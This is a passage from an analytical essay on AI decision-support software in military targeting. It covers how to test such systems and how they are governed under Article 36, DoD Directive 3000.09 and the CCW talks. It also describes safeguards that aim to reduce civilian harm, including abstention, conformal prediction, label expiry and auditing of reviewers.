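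Central Command has since moved in this direction. The most detailed public account is The Yeshiva World's summary of Bloomberg's reporting from September 2026. Working with Palantir and the Pentagon's Maven office, Central Command has altered the Maven Smart System in dozens of ways. The platform can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts work out whether a building is in military or civilian use. Planners also use more public information about civilian activity, and have stricter procedures for updating planned targets before a strike.

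Flagging inconsistencies fits the case for alarms well, because a flag gives someone a reason to stop. Using software to help decide whether a building is military is riskier. An output of "civilian" makes the analyst pause, but a tired analyst may treat "military" as confirmation of the old record. This use would be safer if the software could only raise doubts that a building is military.

Maven still cannot correct the military's authoritative databases, so an analyst may reject a target in one plan and find the same wrong entry in the next. Commanders can also ignore flags, as they reportedly ignored warnings about old intelligence before the Minab strike. A stricter rule would block a flagged strike until a named person had recorded why the flag was wrong.

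No public figures show whether the new checks work. To find out, Central Command would need to count how many flagged targets turned out to be civilian, and have analysts examine a random sample of unflagged targets by hand to see what the software missed. Counting flags alone would not be enough, because a system could flag every target without distinguishing civilian ones from military ones.

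## Testing and legal review of targeting systems

Such spot checks measure a system after it has entered service. A military would rather find errors beforehand, by testing the software and having lawyers review it.

### What an error-free test proves

Suppose a vehicle detector classifies 300 test images without a mistake. Its true error rate could still be above zero, because a rare error may not turn up in 300 tries. If the error rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of no errors in n trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest error rate that a clean result leaves plausible:

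(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

The 300 error-free trials therefore show, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below about 1%. The table applies the rule to a system that scores 55 million phones, the number SKYNET scored, after making no errors in trials on phones whose owners were known to be innocent.

| Error-free trials | Upper bound on the error rate | Innocent phones it might still flag |
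|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 550,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 55,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 5,500 |
| 30 million | 0.00001% | 5 or 6 |

The last row is the error rate SKYNET would have needed for nine in ten flagged phones to belong to couriers. To demonstrate that rate, the NSA would have had to verify the owners of more than half the phones it scored. A single error in the test would have raised the upper bound on the error rate to about 4.7/n.

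The trials also have to be independent. If 3,000 test frames come from ten drone flights, and errors tend to affect a whole flight at once, the real number of trials is closer to ten. The bound is then about 26% instead of 0.1%.

Even a large, independent test measures a system's error rate only under conditions like those tested. Suppose a detector completes 3,000 trials without an error, but a fifth of the scenes it processes in use are of a kind the test left out. It could be wrong on all of those scenes, so its overall error rate could be as high as about 20%. Human Rights Watch cites a Reuters report that Ukraine has opened its battlefield data to its allies' AI models. An ally could run large tests on that data and still not know the error rate in a port on the Persian Gulf.

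And for a label such as "lawful target", a perfect result means only that the model always agreed with whoever wrote the answer key.

In its June 2026 briefing, Human Rights Watch argues that militaries are adopting AI faster than they can test it. Engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that conventional software meets its specification, but such proofs are hard to produce for systems whose outputs are probabilities. Testers therefore rely on simulations and field trials, which give only partial evidence of how a system will perform. Human Rights Watch rejects fielding a system early and withdrawing it if it fails, because commanders would meanwhile be attacking without the information the law requires. It calls for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions.

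A moratorium would do harm if some of these systems make fewer mistakes than people do. The testing argument for a moratorium is also weaker for vehicle detectors than for software that scores people. But the proposed wording would probably still allow alarms that warn of civilians, since these are used to stop attacks rather than justify them.

### Legal review of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Each state reviews its own weapons, and the article does not oblige it to publish the result. The United States is not a party to the protocol but reviews its weapons as a matter of policy.

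Lawyers can disagree about whether decision-support software falls under Article 36. On a narrow reading it does not, because a program that ranks targets does not fire weapons and a person makes the decision. On a broader reading, such software is part of a method of warfare. Human Rights Watch takes roughly this view when it names Article 36 review as one way to find out how AI used in targeting will behave. *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) describes using such software to sort people into targets and non-targets as a method of warfare, though it does not directly discuss whether Article 36 applies.

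The broader reading of Article 36 makes more sense when the output largely determines whom a force attacks, but it doesn't clearly define which tools need review. An outdated map reportedly contributed to the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and nobody proposes reviewing every map under Article 36. One difference is that anyone can read a map, whereas a learned model's rule for picking people is not written down, and probably nobody will examine the model before use if lawyers don't.

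A review of the software alone could miss the danger. Lavender's scores might pass if the lawyers assumed that analysts would investigate every name, but the officers described spending 20 seconds on each target. The review would need to cover the threshold, the time allowed for checking and the people who do it, and retraining the model or lowering the threshold would call for a new review. Wolf also considers the software and its human operators together, and argues that using them may amount to an indiscriminate attack if the software has an extremely high rate of false positives that the operators don't correct.

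### Directive 3000.09

The US Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) replaced a version from November 2012. The directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems and sets guidelines to reduce the probability and consequences of failures. Garamone (2023), in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, explains that commanders and operators must use these weapons with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war.

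Michael Horowitz, a co-author of the aircraft-recognition experiments who ran the Pentagon office for emerging capabilities at the time, said that the directive sets requirements without prohibiting any particular weapon system (Breaking Defense, 2023). It also contains no specific testing protocols for AI, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The directive applies most clearly to a missile that selects its own target, and least clearly to a planning platform like the Maven Smart System, which passes suggestions to staff.

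The directive may change. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the defense secretary to update it within 90 days and then review it every year, according to *Defining Autonomy*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS. The deadline was 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December.

CSIS recommends treating the whole kill chain, from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system, which could bring targeting software under the directive. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues for tighter definitions rather than a wholesale rewrite. It notes that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously and count as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. The Pentagon could remove the human decision from those weapons without changing any software.

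NOTUS reports that some Democrats in Congress fear the update will weaken safety protocols and human input. A Senate panel has approved its own rules, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), but that approval does not make them law.

### The Geneva decision

International negotiations have focused on autonomous weapons. In August 2026 the ICRC (2026) proposed banning those designed or used to target people directly, and limiting the rest to attacking objects that are military by nature. JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) reports that the UN and the ICRC also want to prohibit unpredictable weapons, whose operators cannot foresee the outcome of using force.

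The ICRC's restrictions roughly match what a classifier can and cannot learn from appearance. A tank is military by nature and usually recognisable by sight, while the status of a house or a person depends on things a picture may not show.

The expert group preparing the talks adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, its chair told a UN meeting. On 21 November the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon, gave the group two more years to draft an international instrument. They postponed deciding whether it will be binding, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already governs autonomous weapons. Around 100 countries had wanted binding rules, according to *'Killer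 robots'* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The News International. The convention's parties, however, make decisions by consensus.

The Swiss chair called the result a significant achievement. The ICRC (2026) regretted that states had not agreed to start negotiating binding rules immediately. States did commit to producing a text, which they had not managed in more than ten years of talks. But any large military power can still block a binding version in 2028.

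Even a strict treaty on autonomous weapons might not affect Lavender or Maven, because a person formally approves each target. A state could get around a ban on autonomous weapons that target people if an officer spent 20 seconds approving each name. Unless the drafters define human control by what the person can check, the treaty will not cover the kind of software that militaries are known to have used most widely.

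### Letting the software decline

If tests cannot establish that a system is reliable everywhere, engineers can use abstention, where the system labels a case only when its confidence is high enough and refers the rest to an analyst.

The cost rule from the discussion of Lavender shows where to draw the line. Suppose wrongly labelling a civilian as a target costs 19 units, wrongly clearing a militant costs 1, and referring a case costs 0.2 in analysts' time. With p as the probability that the person is a target, referral is the cheapest choice when

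0.2 < 19 × (1 − p) and 0.2 < p

Given these losses, the system should refer everyone with a p between 0.20 and about 0.99 to an analyst, even someone with a p of 0.97.

Abstention depends on reliable estimates of uncertainty. As the example of the dark rock on snow showed, a model can become more confident as conditions move away from its training data, and the system would never refer a rock scored at 0.999 to the analyst. Abstention also adds to the staff's workload. If the system refers 600 of 1,000 names, a staff that can properly investigate 50 a day will need twelve days, and a commander who wants targets tomorrow will be tempted to narrow the range of scores that the system refers. When nobody has time to check a case, the legal default is to presume, in case of doubt, that the person is a civilian.

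### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a single label with a set of labels and guarantees how often the set will include the correct one. It can be added to any classifier that gives probabilities. For a guarantee of 95%, a common version works like this:

1. Set aside 999 labelled buildings that the model did not train on.
2. For each one, record 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct label. A high number means that the model did badly.
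3. Sort the 999 numbers and take the 950th smallest. Suppose it is 0.70.
4. For a new building, output every label with a probability of at least 0.30 (1 − 0.70).

A building at 0.97 gets the set {military}. One at 0.60 gets {military, civilian}, which shows the analyst that the model's output is inconclusive. The guarantee holds if the new building is like the other 999, because its number is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the order. The number therefore has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 950, in which case the set includes the correct label.

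The 95% guarantee holds even for a badly calibrated model, but it is an average over all buildings. Suppose 900 of 1,000 new buildings are military and 100 are civilian. The guarantee allows 50 errors, and all 50 could be civilian buildings with the output {military}, so half of the civilian buildings would be marked as targets.

Developers can fix this by setting a separate cut-off for civilian buildings, so that no more than about 5% of them are marked {military} alone. They need verified civilian examples, ideally ones that look like targets, which the Israeli army reportedly did not keep. Even with this fix, most of the buildings marked {military} could be civilian if targets are rare. In a town where 20 of 1,000 buildings are military, a 5% error rate would mark 49 of the 980 civilian buildings as {military}.

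The guarantee also assumes that new cases resemble the old ones. Formally, the cases must be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the old and new cases is equally likely. If fighters move from barracks into ordinary houses after the developers set the cut-off, the guarantee no longer holds, but the screen looks the same. Some versions adjust the cut-off as correct answers come in, but in targeting those answers often never become available.

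When the labels are a panel's opinions, the guarantee covers only what that panel would say. Two systems, one calibrated on the academics in the headquarters survey and one on the officers, could give opposite answers about the same attack while each is right 95% of the time by its own panel's standard. Nobody knows how often a panel finds the correct answer, if one exists. If it did so in 90% of cases, the prediction set would be guaranteed to include that answer in only 85%, because the panel's 10% error and the system's 5% error can add up.

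### Better labels

For each case a legal panel reviews, developers could store every member's answer, the evidence they saw and the legal standard they applied, not just the result of the vote. Suppose five lawyers agree on the facts about a full-time clerk in an armed group's military wing. Three follow the broader membership view and say that a force may attack the clerk, while two follow the ICRC's view and disagree. A model trained on the average would output 0.60, which would make a dispute about the law look like uncertainty about the clerk. It would be better for the state to choose a legal standard openly and for developers to keep the two standards separate in the data.

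Panels of lawyers are expensive, and a small panel gives little information about how lawyers in general would vote. If three of five lawyers vote yes, the 95% confidence interval for the share of similar lawyers who would vote yes runs from about 15% to 95%. A panel drawn from one army may also be unanimous because its members had the same training.

Old labels need an expiry date. If a fraction h of correct labels becomes wrong in each period, and the user requires a probability P that a label is still correct, it should expire after

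t = ln(P) / ln(1 − h)

If an entry must be at least 95% likely to be correct, a site label with a 1% chance of becoming wrong each year is usable for about five years. A record of who carries a particular phone might have a 10% chance of becoming wrong each month, which would make it usable for about two weeks. After that, the entry should revert to "unknown" and be blocked from use in a strike until someone has checked it again.

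These rates are invented, so a military would have to estimate its own by rechecking a random sample of old entries. An expired entry would also have to block the strike, not just raise another alert. Under pressure, staff might renew thousands of expiry dates without looking at the sites.

### Monitoring in use

Once a system is in service, developers can supplement spot checks by comparing its inputs with the training data and recording every output and decision. A sudden rise in the share of people scored above the threshold would be a reason to suspend the system, particularly after an evacuation or a change of tactics.

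Counting mistaken strikes is a poor way to monitor a targeting system. If 5% of strikes hit the wrong person and half of those mistakes are discovered, a force will carry out an average of 40 strikes before it learns of a mistake. Auditing proposed targets before any attack is safer and provides more cases to evaluate.

Monitoring should cover the reviewers too. Airports insert images of fake weapons into X-rays of real luggage to see whether screeners notice them. A targeting staff could add cases known to be civilian to the review queue and count how many the reviewers reject. This would measure what Wolf calls the detection rate, the share of the software's false positives that human operators catch. A second system would have to remove the planted cases before they could reach a strike plan. Reviewers might also learn to recognise the planted cases.

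### Facts for the software, law for people

None of these remedies provides an agreed answer about what is lawful. An alternative is to limit software to factual questions, such as how many people entered the yard, whether this is the same car as this morning, or when someone last photographed the site. People would decide whether the facts made the target lawful, and the software would never display the words "military objective". Both the 3/n rule and the conformal guarantee would then apply to facts an army could observe.

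The experiment with fictional rules raises a problem for this proposal, because the answers of people who only recorded facts led to more findings of violations. A model trained on such people's labels might report "armed" or "near a fighter" more readily than a lawyer looking at the same picture would. If the lawyer applied the rule to those reports alone, the verdict would be harsher even though no software had made a legal judgement. To limit this, labellers should know what their answers are for, and the lawyer should see the picture.

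Deciding which questions targeting software should answer is also partly a legal judgement. Software that reports only a man's incriminating visits may describe each one accurately and still make him look guilty. Counting the people in a yard leaves little room for judgement or selective reporting, but "suspicious behaviour" is a judgement even when the software reports it as a fact.

Wolf's analysis of the duty to verify targets divides the use of decision-support software into stages. In the first, which Wolf calls legal qualification, people decide which class of persons or objects they may lawfully attack. They then choose a method and a set of features for recognising members of that class. Next, the software and its operators classify individuals. Finally, someone must identify and locate each target.

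Wolf finds few signs that states intend to use AI for legal qualification. Lavender, as the officers describe it, already followed a version of the proposed division. People decided that Hamas operatives were lawful targets, and the software was used for the apparently factual task of identifying them. This division did not protect civilians when "operative" was loosely defined or when a militant's phone had passed to his brother.

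Wolf distinguishes legally determinative features, which make a target lawful, from proxy features, which are only correlated with them. Carrying munitions for an armed group is a determinative feature, while changing phones often is a proxy. This distinction suggests a stricter division, under which software could report that a man is loading shells onto a lorry, but not that he is probably a militant, judging by his contacts.

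Wolf would not go that far, because a uniform is also a proxy, and a very reliable one in a war between regular armies. Weak proxies can also be strong when combined. In Wolf's example, someone who shows all ten of a set of features has a 90% probability of being a target, and someone who shows nine has a 75% or 80% probability. Requiring a complete match reduces mistakes but can miss many real targets. In another of Wolf's examples, it misses half of them.

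Wolf argues that attackers must do everything feasible to verify targets at every stage, rather than that proxies should be banned. If the duty covered only the decision about whether a target is lawful, pilots could lawfully bomb from so high that they hit a similar factory instead of the one that was carefully assessed. Software also needs verification at each stage because errors compound. If 90% of the people on a list are militants and a second program finds the right person 90% of the time, only about 81% of the strikes will reach the militant they were meant for.

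On this account, a precaution is feasible when its benefit to civilians outweighs the military disadvantage it causes. The first step is to measure what Wolf calls the rate of false positives, meaning the share of flagged people who are not targets. Halving a rate of two in ten spares 100 people per 1,000 flagged, while halving a rate of one in 100 spares five. The law might therefore require a delay that hurts the operation in the first case but not in the second.

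This is a sensible way to decide how much checking a detector of uniforms or tanks needs, because an army can measure how often it is wrong. It is much less useful for detecting hidden membership of an armed group, because the calculation requires an error rate that nobody can measure without independently knowing who is a member, and the attacker estimates both sides of the balance. An army could also draw up a list so long that careful checking appeared infeasible. Human Rights Watch persuasively argues that a party that shortens its own time for verification cannot use the lack of time as an excuse. For software that infers membership, the stricter division seems safer.

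The system would still depend on the operator who reviews its output. Wolf distinguishes a plausibility test, in which an operator looks at a proposed target and some of the data and asks whether it seems right, from a check against a feature the software has not used. Only the second adds new evidence. The reported check that Lavender's targets were male is an example, though a weak one, because it cannot distinguish a militant from a male civilian. An analyst who reads "two men, one long object, 30 metres from a known fighter" and has 20 seconds to respond will probably accept whatever those facts suggest, in which case whoever chose the questions the software answers will in effect have made the legal judgement.
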